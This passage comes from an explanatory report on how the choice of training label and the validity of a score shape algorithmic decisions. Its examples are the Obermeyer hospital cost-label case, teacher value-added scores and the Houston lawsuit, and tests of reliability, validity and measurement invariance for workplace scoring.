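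Cost is a defensible label because these programmes exist partly to save money, and early help may save the most on the patients who will cost the most. The choice was also normal in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten leading algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the choice was reasonable, but reply that such programmes do not reduce every kind of cost. They work mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care. That is a good reason to prefer avoidable cost or health as the label. A finance department forecasting next year's bills should still predict total cost.

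Doctors, who made the final decision for most patients, did little to correct the scores. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions from the same score bands would have produced 26.9%.

### What the industry has done since

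The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients, and confirmed the result. Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The maker and the researchers then replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to develop a better label together for a later version.

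Progress elsewhere is harder to judge. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) wrote that biased algorithms were in use throughout the American health system. They based this on work with dozens of organisations, which were not a random sample. There is now plenty of guidance, including *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2024), which recommends that publishers of health datasets explain who chose the labels and how they produced them, and flag risky labels, such as cost used as a proxy for need.

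*AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes an algorithm that predicted how long patients would stay in hospital, so that case managers could free up beds by concentrating on patients with short predicted stays. Patients from poorer postcodes tended to stay longer and would have received less help, so the developers abandoned the algorithm before using it. But *Bias in AI systems* (2026) still describes racial bias as a common result of training on billing codes instead of illness. There is much more advice to change labels than evidence of how many health systems have done so.

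### Why more data does not fix the label

The hospital case has a simple general form. Suppose that

L = a × T

where L is the label, T is the true level of the construct, and a is the fraction of it that the records capture. Let a be 1 for group A and 0.7 for group B. Two people with a true need of 80 then have labels of 80 and 56. If the programme admits everyone with a predicted label of at least 70, the person from group A gets in and the person from group B does not. Someone from group B would need a true level of 100 to qualify.

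More records of the same kind do not correct an error that a whole group shares. They only make the model better at predicting 56 for a member of group B whose true level is 80. The shortfall is also largest for the people who most need help, rising from 3 points at a true level of 10 to 24 points at a true level of 80.

This calculation assumes that the model can distinguish the two groups from its inputs, even if group membership isn't one of them. If the inputs instead measured need perfectly but contained no information about group, and the groups were the same size at every level of need, the model would predict the average label at each level, 0.85 × T. Both people with a need of 80 would get a prediction of 68, and the ranking would be fair despite the biased label. Real inputs usually do contain some information about group. Past spending is an especially bad input for this reason,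 because the barriers that kept last year's bills low will probably keep next year's low too.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (2021) that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others. For example, anyone who checked the hospital algorithm's predictions against actual costs, group by group, would have found almost nothing wrong. The bias appeared only when researchers used medical records that the algorithm's developers had not used as the label.

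Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared several causes of unfairness. They used five datasets of personal records in tables and two of medical images, and altered the training data in three ways. They removed some or all of a disadvantaged group's records, changed some of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, and strengthened or weakened the inputs that reveal who belongs to the group. They then tested the models on data without these changes.

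Removing records did less harm than most researchers in the field had assumed. Wrong labels combined with inputs that revealed group membership did far more harm, as expected from the arithmetic above. The researchers left the test data unaltered, but those data were not necessarily accurate. In the COMPAS dataset, for example, records of reoffending depend on whom the police arrest. Still, the result matters for employers, who often hear that they should make their training data more representative. If managers underrate women, adding more of their ratings of women will make the model reproduce that bias more accurately.

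### When extra inputs make predictions worse

Adding inputs to a model can make it worse if the label it is trained to predict is biased, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. Developers often include every input they have, on the theory that useful inputs will improve the model and useless ones will do no harm. This theory is sound if the label is right.

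Suppose a shop chain wants to know how skilled its salespeople are and uses next year's sales as the label. Sales depend on skill, luck and the branch, and a busy branch adds 20 to anyone's total. Average skill is 80, and skill and luck vary by equal amounts. Two people each sold 100 last year, one in a busy branch and the other in a quiet one. Without the extra 20, the person in the busy branch would have sold 80, which is average, so the best estimate of that person's skill is 80. The person in the quiet branch sold 20 more than average without help from the branch. About half of that was probably luck, so the best estimate of that person's skill is 90.

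A model that uses only last year's sales gives both people the same prediction. If the chain adds the branch as an input, the model predicts sales of 100 for the first person (80 plus 20) and 90 for the second. Both predictions are more accurate, but the less skilled person now ranks first. The chain could make better use of the branch data by subtracting 20 from the busy branch's sales before training, which corrects the label.

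Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the label, X the inputs already in the model and Z a possible extra input. If the model's prediction changes in a straight line with Z, then leaving Z out gives better predictions of Y whenever

Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y′, Z | X) have opposite signs

on average. This means that, among people who are alike on the other inputs, Z goes up with the label but down with the true outcome, or the reverse. Leaving Z out also helps if it has no such relationship with the true outcome at all. On the other hand, if the label differs from the truth only by independent random noise, extra inputs will generally help.

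They applied the idea to the hospital case, using an artificial version of the data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. One model predicted future cost from 150 inputs, and the other predicted it from 128, which included current health but not past costs or demographic details. For every programme size they tried, the model with fewer inputs found more of the patients who would go on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it also selected more Black patients. An organisation that can't obtain a better label may still be able to improve its score by removing inputs.

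It is hard to know which inputs to remove, because a developer can calculate how each one relates to the label but usually not to the true outcome. The researchers also studied criminal risk scores, using records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies, but they had to simulate actual offending. Leaving out the neighbourhood helped under some assumptions about crime and hurt under others. They suggest measuring the true outcome for a small sample of people, which may be too few to train a model but enough to choose its inputs.

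### Labels that depend on earlier decisions

Guerdan and colleagues count faulty measurement, the problem discussed so far, as one of five ways a label can mislead. They trace the other four with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. All four arise when the decision that a score informs also affects the outcome, and they would remain even if the measurement were perfect.

A school may want to know which pupils will fail without a tutor. Its records show who failed, but some pupils already had tutors. A pupil who passed only because of the tutor is labelled "passed", so a model trained on these records will predict a low risk of failure for similar pupils, and the school may stop helping them. This is an *intervention effect*. Guerdan and colleagues cite work by Coston and others showing that ordinary models underestimate the risk for the high-risk people who respond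 best to help.

Hiring produces the other three problems. An employer has performance reviews only for the people it hired, so it never learns how the rejected applicants would have done (*selective labels*). If it hired few people from one group, the model will have little data on that group, and those few may be unusual (*selection bias*). Recruiters may also have relied on something they didn't record, such as how an applicant handled a difficult question. If that quality also affects later performance, people who were hired differ from rejected applicants with identical files (*confounding*), and standard statistical corrections based on the files cannot fully remove the difference.

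Guerdan and colleagues recommend separating operationalization, which they call the measurement step, from the prediction step, in which a model learns to predict the resulting label. Testing on held-out records checks only the prediction step. The researchers list five published methods for combining human and machine decisions that assume the label and the construct are the same.

### Labels at work

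Employers can train a model to rank applicants or employees using past ratings, promotions, length of service or sales as labels, but each of these depends on more than how well someone works.

| Label | What else affects it | Whose label may be too low |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's rating | The manager's opinions, how often the two meet, weeks of absence | Remote staff, people who took leave |
| Promotion | Vacancies, who has a senior supporter | People who do the tasks that win no credit |
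| Length of service | Outside offers, child care, visas, layoffs | People who left for reasons unrelated to their work |
| Sales | Territory, season, inherited customers | People with a weak territory, part-time staff |

Length of service and sales, like activity logs and medical bills, can be recorded exactly and still be poor proxies. If a payroll system correctly records that a woman left after fourteen months, a model trained to predict length of service will count this against applicants who resemble her, whether she left because she was bad at the job or because her manager refused to change her shifts. Length of service is still the right thing to predict when a firm wants to know how many people it must recruit next year.

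Ratings can reflect work that no log records, but they also reflect managers' biases, which a model trained on them will repeat. If an employee got a lower rating because they took leave, training a model to predict that rating extends the mistake to people who have not yet been hired.

What a model should predict depends on how the prediction will be used. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes how Austria's public employment service scored job seekers on their employment prospects. Women, older people and disabled people received lower scores, which reduced their access to support. If a model of this kind learns from who found work in the past, its low scores may be quite accurate, since employers' prejudices affect who gets hired. But a low chance of finding work without help may be a reason to offer someone more of it. The service needs to know how much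 difference its help would make, which a record of who found work does not show.

### A procedure for choosing the label

Suppose an employer with 1,000 staff has 30 places on a management course and wants a model to suggest candidates. The employer should write down the ideal target before anyone looks at the available data. "Would lead a team well a year after the course" and "would improve most by taking the course" are different targets and may favour different people. The second depends on how much the course itself would cause each person to improve. Health systems avoided the equivalent question by assuming that the sickest patients would benefit most, and an employer that makes a similar assumption should at least state it.

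The next task is to list the possible labels, including those that the employer does not yet have but could collect. The list will include past ratings and promotions. It should also include ratings of managers by their own teams, even if nobody has gathered them, because the people affected sometimes provide a better label than the experts. For example, slides published by the National Academies, an American scientific advisory body, describe patients who report more knee pain than others whose X-rays doctors have graded as equally severe. When researchers trained a model to predict the patients' own pain reports from the X-rays alone, its scores accounted for much of this gap. The X-rays showed damage inside the knee that the doctors' grades had missed, so the extra pain did not come only from causes outside it.

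For each label, the employer should then ask how an entry comes to be recorded, separately for each group. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) asks whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. That is the right question, but it is easier to answer yes when thinking of patients in general than after considering whether a sick person with two jobs and no car runs up the same medical bills as an equally sick person with neither problem. For promotions, the employer should ask who has to propose a candidate and which employees those people know.

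The employer can now train a model on each plausible label, with the same inputs and method, and compare the results. It should check how well each model predicts every label, including its own, which Guerdan and colleagues call outcome cross-validation. It should also look at who makes the top 30 under each label. Suppose the model trained on promotions puts 6 women there, the one trained on ratings 9, and the one trained on team feedback 14. In this example, the choice of label can more than double the number of women in the top 30, but the counts don't establish which label is right.

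Agreement between labels is reassuring only if the labels come from different sources. Ratings and promotions usually come from the same managers, so a model that predicts both well may only be predicting what those managers like. The employer could get better evidence from a small reference sample, by asking trained observers to assess 60 current team leaders and checking which model's ranking best matches the assessments. However, 60 people are too few to compare small groups with any confidence.

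Statistical tools can help compare possible labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested AEquity, a metric based on how easily a model learns from each group's data. Among high-risk patients, AEquity values differed between Black and White patients when the label was cost, but not when it was chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, the values differed whichever label the researchers used, so the metric can help detect a problem but can't be used to certify that a label is fair.

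Finally, the employer should ask how wrong the label would have to be to change a decision, which statisticians call a sensitivity analysis. With a cut-off of 70, someone with a predicted score of 63 would qualify if the label captured 90% or less of the true level for their group. An employer that cannot rule out a 10% shortfall has no good reason to treat that person as a clear rejection. If many decisions are this fragile under every available label, the money is better spent on collecting a new label than on building a more elaborate model.

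## Testing whether a score measures what it claims to measure

An organisation needs to check whether a score measures the construct it is meant to measure. A model's accuracy in predicting its label can't show this. Psychologists faced the problem long before machine learning. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced *construct validity*, the degree to which evidence supports interpreting and using a score as a measure of the construct. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske added that a measure should agree with other measures of the same construct, but not too closely with measures of different constructs. Messick later argued that the consequences of using a score also bear on its validity, a view that is still controversial.

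Jacobs and Wallach combine these ideas into one test of reliability and seven of validity. They treat validity as a matter of degree, so no single result is enough to determine how valid a score is.

| Test | Question | Data needed | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | Does the score stay the same when the construct has not changed? | Two scores for each person | Large swings for no apparent reason |
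| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible? | The opinions of people who know the work | Scores that nobody familiar with the work can believe |
| Content validity | Does the score combine the right ingredients in the right way? | A written definition of the construct and a full list of ingredients | Missing parts, irrelevant parts or a wrong formula |
| Convergent validity | Does the score agree with sound measures of the same construct? | A reference measure for the same people | Disagreement that nobody can justify |
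| Discriminant validity | Does the score reflect some other construct? | Records of what it should not measure | A stronger link with the other construct than theory would suggest |
| Predictive validity | Does the score predict related facts that played no part in calculating it? | Those facts, from before or after the score | A weak link, or none |
| Hypothesis validity | Do the scores support what researchers already know about the construct? | An established finding to check | Scores that contradict the finding |
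| Consequential validity | What happens when people use the score? | Records of decisions and their effects | Harm that the organisation would not accept |

Teacher value-added scores are a good example, because researchers have studied them closely and school districts have dismissed teachers over them. Amrein-Beardsley, Lavery and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Validity Evidence Surrounding the Use of Value-Added Models*, reviewed 75 articles and noted that few American districts had stopped using the scores, although federal law no longer pushed districts to use them.

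### How a value-added score works

A value-added model estimates how much a teacher raises pupils' test results compared with an average teacher. Many American districts have used EVAAS, a system sold by the software company SAS. For one subject, the version that Jacobs and Wallach describe comes down to

y = μ + Σ(w × τ) + ε

Here y is a pupil's test score, and μ is the state or district average for that grade and year. Each τ is one teacher's effect on the pupil, and w is the share of the pupil's teaching in the subject that this teacher provided. The sum Σ covers everyone who has taught the pupil the subject, in this grade or earlier, and ε is random error.

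Suppose the average is 50. A pupil's current teacher has an effect of +4. Last year two teachers shared the class equally, one with an effect of −2 and the other with +6, so they contribute −1 and +3. The equation gives 50 + 4 − 1 + 3 = 56. If the pupil scores 53, the error is −3.

The software estimates teachers' effects from pupils' scores and timetables. A teacher's effectiveness, q, is the average μ plus the sum of that teacher's effects on all their pupils. Each teacher's estimate starts at the average and moves away only as evidence builds up, so the estimate for a teacher with few pupils tends to stay near the average. The equation has no term for tutoring, illness or trouble at home, so the teacher's estimate may include some of the effects of these factors.

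Houston's school district used EVAAS from 2011 to 2015, and its teachers sued. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas explains that the ratings came from dividing each teacher's EVAAS score by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. A result below −2 meant "well below" average, and one from −2 up to −1 meant "below". If two teachers' pupils both fell 3 points short, a teacher with a standard error of 2 would get −1.5 ("below"), and one with a standard error of 1 would get −3 ("well below"). The second teacher would get the worse rating only because the estimate was more precise, for example because it was based on more pupils.

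### Reliability

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* defines reliability in the usual way, as the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true scores. If random error causes 40% of the variation, reliability is 0.6. Nobody can observe the true scores, so researchers usually measure the same people twice and correlate the results. A correlation of 1 means the first score predicts the second exactly, and a correlation of 0 means it doesn't help predict the second.

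Jacobs and Wallach take an example from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Tim Clifford, a New York City teacher with more than 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 on a value-added model one year and 96 the next. His teaching can hardly have changed that much, so at least one of the scores was probably very wrong.

One teacher's scores don't show how common such swings are. In *The Inter-Temporal Variability of Teacher Effect Estimates*, McCaffrey, Sass and colleagues (2009) studied mathematics teachers in five large Florida districts and found that the teachers' scores were about as stable as productivity measures in other occupations. Correlations between scores in one year and the next were 0.2 to 0.5 in elementary schools and 0.3 to 0.7 in middle schools.

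If the correlation is 0.4 and scores follow a normal distribution, about 43% of the teachers in the bottom quarter one year will be there again the next year, compared with 25% if the scores were random. About one in 200 teachers at the 6th percentile will jump to the 96th or higher the next year. Clifford's experience was therefore unusual, but a city with many thousands of teachers should expect a few like it.

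Some of the year-to-year change in teachers' scores is real. In the Florida data, noise in pupils' test results caused roughly 30–60% of the variation in teachers' scores. About half of the remaining variation among elementary teachers, and 70% among middle-school teachers, persisted from year to year. The rest came from factors that changed over time for the same teacher. A correlation between years treats those changes as error, so it understates reliability.

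The correlation between a teacher's scores in different years understates how much one score reveals about long-run performance, which is what matters in deciding whom to keep. If each score consists of a stable part plus independent yearly variation, the correlation between one score and the stable part is the square root of the correlation between years. When the correlation between years is 0.4, one score has a correlation of 0.63 with the stable part, and a three-year average has a correlation of about 0.82. But the American Statistical Association's *ASA Statement on Using Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment* (2014) warns that more years of data don't help if a model undervalues teachers of certain pupils.

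### Face and content validity

Checking face validity means showing the scores to people who know the work and asking whether they look plausible. Clifford's two scores fail this check. However, plausible scores are only weak evidence that a measure is valid, and Jacobs and Wallach expect that COMPAS scores would mostly look plausible. An odd-looking score may also be correct if the people checking it have misjudged a colleague.

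Content validity requires more work, because someone has to write down what the construct includes. The American Statistical Association points out that no test fully covers a curriculum, and that value-added scores don't explicitly credit a teacher for encouraging creativity or helping colleagues teach better. The objection dates back to at least 1917, when Pittenger, in an article cited by Amrein-Beardsley and colleagues, wrote that pupils' results would be the ideal basis for judging teachers if anyone could measure all the results of teaching and isolate one teacher's share. A district can answer part of the objection by saying the score measures only teachers' effect on test results, but then it should not call the score "effectiveness".

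A score's accuracy depends on its formula as well as its inputs. The EVAAS equation carries a fourth-grade teacher's effect into a pupil's fifth-grade score at full strength. *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II* (Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, 2013) confirmed earlier findings that teachers' effects on test scores fade quickly. Suppose last year's teacher raised a pupil's score by 6 points and only 2 of them remain. The equation still includes all 6, so the missing 4 may be attributed to this year's teacher.

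### Convergent validity

The usual check on a value-added score is to compare it with classroom observations or a principal's judgement. Jacobs and Wallach describe Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher who received a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents. Such a disagreement is a good reason to investigate before acting on the score. It doesn't prove that the score was wrong, since the reviewers may have liked her for reasons unrelated to how much her pupils learned.

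Random error weakens the correlation between any two measures, so some disagreement is inevitable. The highest correlation to expect is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If value-added scores have a reliability of 0.5 and principals' ratings have a reliability of 0.6, the highest expected correlation is about 0.55, even if both measure the same thing.

The two measures also have to be independent. The Houston teachers alleged that the district made supervisors match their ratings of classroom teaching to EVAAS scores. The district denied it, and the judge found enough evidence on both sides to leave the point open. If the teachers were right, agreement between the ratings and the scores showed only that supervisors had followed instructions.

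### Discriminant validity

According to Jacobs and Wallach, EVAAS consistently gave lower scores to teachers in schools with more non-white pupils, poorer pupils, English learners and pupils in special education. They think social inequality is a far more likely explanation than better teachers choosing other schools, but the pattern alone can't show which is right. In *Methodological Concerns About the Education Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS)*, Amrein-Beardsley and Geiger analysed Houston's data and concluded more cautiously that EVAAS was about as valid and reliable as other value-added models but "possibly more biased", because scores varied with the school's make-up.

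Campbell and Fiske's method separates constructs by measuring at least two of them in at least two ways, though few employers have that many measures. For example, a school could use both observers and pupil surveys to assess teachers' skill in explaining and their skill in keeping order. The observers' ratings of explaining should agree more with the pupils' ratings of explaining than with the observers' own ratings of order.

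*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, by Amanda Coston, proposes a test that needs less data. A model should predict its stated target better than it predicts something it should not be measuring. It may predict the second thing to some extent, because the two can be related. For a law school admissions model, the acceptable outcomes could be first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam, and the unacceptable one could be race. The test has five steps:

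1. Collect all the outcomes, each with two possible values, for people whose data did not train the model.
2. Use some of these people to convert the model's score into a probability of each outcome, separately for each one. This shows how much the score reveals about an outcome, whatever the developers meant it to predict.
3. For everyone else, calculate how far each probability was from what happened. This error is the *loss*.
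4. Rank each person's losses from smallest to largest. With four outcomes, the average rank of race would be 2.5 if the model predicted all of them equally well, and higher if it predicted race worse.
5. Shuffle the losses within each person many times, and count how often race gets an average rank at least as high as its real one. If this happens in fewer than 5% of shuffles, the model passes.

If there is only one acceptable outcome, a standard test on the difference between the two losses replaces the last two steps. Testing several models or several unacceptable outcomes requires stricter thresholds, because a model could pass one of the tests by luck. Failing does not prove a model invalid, because the sample may have been too small.

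Coston trained a model to predict first-year grades from admission test scores and college grades. The model passed for gender, which it predicted worst of the four outcomes for 45.7% of people and best for 2.4%. It failed for race, which it predicted best for 91%. A second version, trained to hide information about race, also failed.

The results for race are hard to interpret, because 93% of the people in the data were white. If the model's score were pure noise, step 2 would give everyone a 93% probability of being white, which is a small error for 93% of them. It would give everyone about a 50% probability of above-median grades, which is a large error for all of them. As long as fewer than 93% passed the bar exam, race would look like the best-predicted outcome for most people, even though the score contained no information about it. The paper presents step 2 as a correction for differences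 in how common the outcomes are, but the correction is only partial.

Still, the concern about the first model seems justified. The model scored 0.89 for race, 0.76 for passing the bar and only 0.63 for first-year grades on the ranking measure, where guessing scores 0.5 regardless of how common an outcome is. The concern is less clearly justified for the second version, whose correlation with race was 0.10, down from 0.39. That version may have failed largely because so many of the people were white.

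The test also failed to show that COMPAS scores predict re-arrest better than they predict being under 25 or being Black. The result for race narrowly missed the threshold, with a p-value of 0.0255 against 0.025. Most defendants were over 25, so the result for age may have the same problem as the race result in the law school data. Passing the test would not have validated COMPAS, because the test does not check whether re-arrest is an acceptable outcome to use.

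### Predictive validity

The best evidence for value-added scores comes from what happened to pupils later. Chetty and colleagues linked school records from a large city to tax records and followed about one million children into adulthood. They measured the effect of having a teacher one standard deviation better, roughly the difference between an average teacher and one better than 84% of colleagues. One year with the better teacher raised the chance of attending college at age 20 by 0.82 percentage points, from an average of 37%, and earnings at age 28 by 1.3%. These pupils were also less likely to have children as teenagers.

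Such comparisons could mislead if the better teachers also got pupils with better prospects. Chetty and colleagues adjusted for earlier test scores and family background, then used a second method based on staff changes. If a teacher with high scores leaves a school, the next year's class in that grade should do worse than the previous class, even though the families are much the same. This method gave almost the same effect on college attendance, 0.86 percentage points, but it wasn't precise enough to estimate the effect on earnings.

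Chetty and colleagues calculated that replacing a teacher in the bottom 5% with an average one would raise the pupils' lifetime earnings by about $250,000 per classroom, in present value. The gain falls to about $185,000 when a school has to identify those teachers from three years of noisy scores. Only an estimated 3.2% of the elementary mathematics teachers whom the scores placed in the bottom 5% were really above the median. Chetty and colleagues state that these figures assume the scores stay equally informative once jobs depend on them.

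Rothstein (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, repeated the work with data from North Carolina. He first checked whether test results change as much as the value-added scores predict when staff change, which would give a slope of 1. Using the original method, he got 1.03, close to the New York result. But staff changes also "predicted" pupils' results from the previous year, before those pupils had met the new teachers, with a slope of 0.144 where it should have been zero. This suggested that the classes had changed along with the teachers.

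After this adjustment, Rothstein's preferred estimate of the slope was about 0.85. He estimated that the variance of the bias in teachers' scores was 10–35% as large as the variance of their real effects. That bias would matter most for teachers who regularly get unusual classes, such as classes of very advanced pupils. When he added controls, the estimated effects on pupils' adult lives also shrank by 33–80%, and none of his estimates from staff changes was clearly different from zero.

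Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff replied in the same journal issue with *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers* (2017). They created artificial data in which all their assumptions were true and still got Rothstein's results. They argued that the link with the previous year's results arises because those same results go into the value-added scores, and that his way of filling in missing scores creates bias. Bacher-Hicks, Kane and Staiger, in *Validating Teacher Effect Estimates Using Changes in Teacher Assignments in Los Angeles*, also found that the scores predicted test results without bias. In response to Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff's first argument, Rothstein said that the link also appears when he replaces the earlier test results with predictions from characteristics such as race and free school meals.

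The disagreement about test results is fairly narrow, since even a slope of 0.85 means most of the predicted difference between teachers is real. Rothstein, an expert witness for the Houston teachers, agreed in his testimony that there was "pretty good evidence" linking EVAAS scores to teachers' effects on test growth. The effects on adult earnings are much less certain.

None of this evidence applies directly to a district that dismisses teachers based on their scores. Rothstein notes that the models used in real evaluations generally adjust for fewer pupil characteristics than the one Chetty and colleagues built. The American Statistical Association says the studies took place where little depended on the teachers' scores. It also reports that teachers account for only about 1–14% of the variation in pupils' test scores. A model therefore has to separate a small effect from many larger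 ones, though this doesn't mean that teachers hardly matter.

### Hypothesis validity

Jacobs and Wallach think it extremely unlikely that scores as unstable as value-added scores would support most interesting hypotheses about teaching. That seems too pessimistic. Random error averages out over large groups, so a measure too noisy to judge one teacher can still be good enough to test a theory about thousands of them. If teaching quality affects college attendance, attendance should change for the first class affected by a staff change and not for earlier classes. Chetty and colleagues found this pattern using noisy scores.

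### Consequences, and whether they belong to validity

Jacobs and Wallach follow Messick in counting a score's consequences as part of its validity, because a measure can change how people understand the quality it is meant to measure. If a district dismisses teachers for low value-added scores, its staff may come to see good teaching as whatever raises test results. Amrein-Beardsley and colleagues note that the main American professional standards for testing, last revised in 2014, also list consequences as one of five sources of validity evidence.

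The case against this view is that it confuses whether a score is accurate with whether it is used well. A value-added score could be accurate even if dismissing the lowest-scoring tenth of teachers is foolish. People who call both problems "invalidity" may try to repair the model when they should change the policy, or reject a sound measure because they dislike how it is used. It also seems odd for a score's validity to depend on decisions its developer does not control.

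This objection applies to a broader view than Messick held. He thought harm counted against validity only when it came from a flaw in the measurement, such as a missing part of the construct. If a teacher of disabled pupils loses her job because the model predicts the wrong rate of progress for them, the harm is evidence of a measurement error. If she loses it because the score correctly shows that she teaches badly, any objection is to the policy rather than the measurement.

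Much of the dispute is about terminology, since both sides want someone to examine the consequences. Keeping findings about accuracy separate from findings about consequences is probably more useful to an employer, because they call for different remedies. But under either definition, an employer that has checked only accuracy still needs to examine the consequences.

### The Houston case

Houston's school district used value-added scores in dismissing teachers. From 2012 to 2014, pupils' performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal. The district made low value-added scores one of its reasons for not renewing a contract, and aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. It fell far short of that goal, but between 20% and 25% of those teachers left in each of the three school years from 2011 to 2014.

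The teachers' union and nine teachers sued in 2014. SAS treated its software as a trade secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could check a score. The teachers' expert had much more access than any teacher but still could not reproduce the scores. The district had also told staff that it would not correct individual mistakes promptly, because changing one teacher's information meant paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could change everyone else's results.

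In May 2017 the judge, Stephen Smith, allowed one claim to go to trial: that the district had denied teachers a fair procedure. Without the data and the code, teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores. He rejected the claim that EVAAS was too poor a measure to be a rational way of judging teachers. He wrote that the constitutional standard is very lenient and allows governments to use "blunt tools".

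The ruling therefore concerned whether anyone could check the arithmetic, a question that comes before any test of validity. The court's reasoning would not have helped a teacher whose score was calculated correctly but measured the wrong thing. *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reports that the district settled that October, agreeing to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop using "unverifiable" value-added scores as a basis for dismissal. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016.

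### An example: an email-activity score

Suppose a firm with 400 office staff counts the emails each person sends, converts the count to a scale from 0 to 100, and calls the result "productivity".

The score would probably pass the reliability test. The firm could calculate it separately for odd and even weeks over three months and correlate the two sets of results. People's habits and duties change slowly, so the correlation might well be 0.8 or more, higher than for most value-added scores. A high correlation would show only that the firm had measured something stable.

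To check face validity, the firm could show team leaders the twenty highest and twenty lowest scores. Some would make sense, such as a low score for someone who has stopped answering customers, but others would not, such as a low score for the engineer whom everyone asks for help. Checking content validity needs no statistics. The score would fail that test because the count leaves out so much of the work.

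To test convergent validity, the firm could ask experienced staff to rate finished work from 60 people without seeing their scores or names. Suppose the ratings have a correlation of 0.2 with the email score. With 60 people, the true correlation could plausibly be from about −0.06 to 0.43, so the firm could rule out close agreement but not a modest link.

The score would probably do worst on discriminant validity, because the number of emails people send depends heavily on their role. A salesperson may send ten times as many as an analyst. The firm could apply Coston's test, with above-median work ratings as the acceptable outcome and working in a customer-facing role as the unacceptable one. It should choose a sample in which about half the people have such roles, to avoid the problem with the law school data. If the score predicts people's roles better than the quality of their work, it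 fails the test, and the firm should stop comparing people across roles.

Within one role, the score might predict performance to some degree. On a support desk, people who send more replies may also resolve more cases, though this is evidence for the score only if the number of cases is not already part of it. Another test is whether scores rise over new employees' first six months, when we would expect them to get better at their jobs. Their email counts might fall over that period because they have fewer questions to ask, and the score would then show them getting worse.

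The result of the last test depends on how the firm uses the count. If the firm only wants to know how much email storage to buy, the count is a good measure and nobody is harmed. If it lays off the 40 people with the lowest counts, it will probably lose analysts and keep salespeople, regardless of how well they do their jobs.

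## Testing whether a score means the same thing for different groups

A score can agree well with a reference measure across a whole workforce and still be wrong for part of it. If 90% of the staff work online and 10% visit clients, an activity score that works for the online staff will look valid overall. *Whose Polarization Is It?* (2026), which tests measures of how divided a social network is, similarly argues that a measure that consistently underestimates or overestimates polarization for minorities is inequitable, however well it works overall.

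### Why the usual fairness check can miss the error

Developers usually check fairness by testing whether a model's predictions match the recorded outcomes on average in each group, or whether the model makes mistakes equally often in each group. As the hospital algorithm showed, neither check can detect label-choice bias, because the recorded outcomes contain the same error as the predictions.

*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) studies this problem in criminal risk scores, where the data cover arrests but the public cares about offences. Suppose a model gives 100 people in each of two groups a 30% risk, and the police later arrest 30 from each group. The model looks fair. But suppose the police caught every offender in the first group and only three-quarters of those in the second. Then 30 people offended in the first group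 and 40 in the second, so the model overstates the first group's risk relative to the second's.

The size of this problem probably depends on the crime. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys suggesting that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, but Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that unequal policing is not a major factor.

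### Measurement invariance

A measure has *measurement invariance* if people with the same true level of the construct have the same chances of getting each score, whichever group they belong to. *Position* (2025), a paper on giving human tests to AI systems, quotes the formal definition that Meredith published in 1993. In the notation used here, it is

F(X | T, g) = F(X | T)

where F is the distribution of the score X, T is the true level and g is the group. Once someone knows a person's true level, learning the person's group should not change what score they expect.

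A measure can partly meet this condition. Suppose X = λT + b + e, where b and e are the shared and random errors as before, and λ is the number of points the score rises for each extra point of the construct. Psychologists distinguish several levels of invariance, each supporting more comparisons than the one before.

| Equal in all groups | Usual name | What an employer can then compare |
|---|---|---|
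| λ | Metric | Differences between people within each group |
| λ and b | Strong, or scalar | The groups' averages as well |
| λ, b and the spread of e | Strict | Individuals from different groups against one cut-off |

An employer that uses the same cut-off for everyone therefore needs the strictest level. The next two examples show what can happen when b or e differs between groups. These differences are the two basic forms of differential measurement error.

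### A group whose work the system under-records

Suppose groups A and B perform equally well. The system records A's work correctly, with an average score of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, but misses five points' worth of work for everyone in B, so B averages 45 with the same standard deviation. The employer lays off everyone who scores below 37.

If the scores follow a normal distribution, 9.7% of A and 21.2% of B lose their jobs. With accurate records, 9.7% of each group would have lost their jobs, so the error accounts for more than half of the layoffs in B.

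An American employer might check this result with the four-fifths rule. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. In a layoff, the people "selected" could be those who keep their jobs. Here 90.3% of A and 78.8% of B keep their jobs, a ratio of 0.87, so the employer passes even though B's layoff rate is more than double A's.

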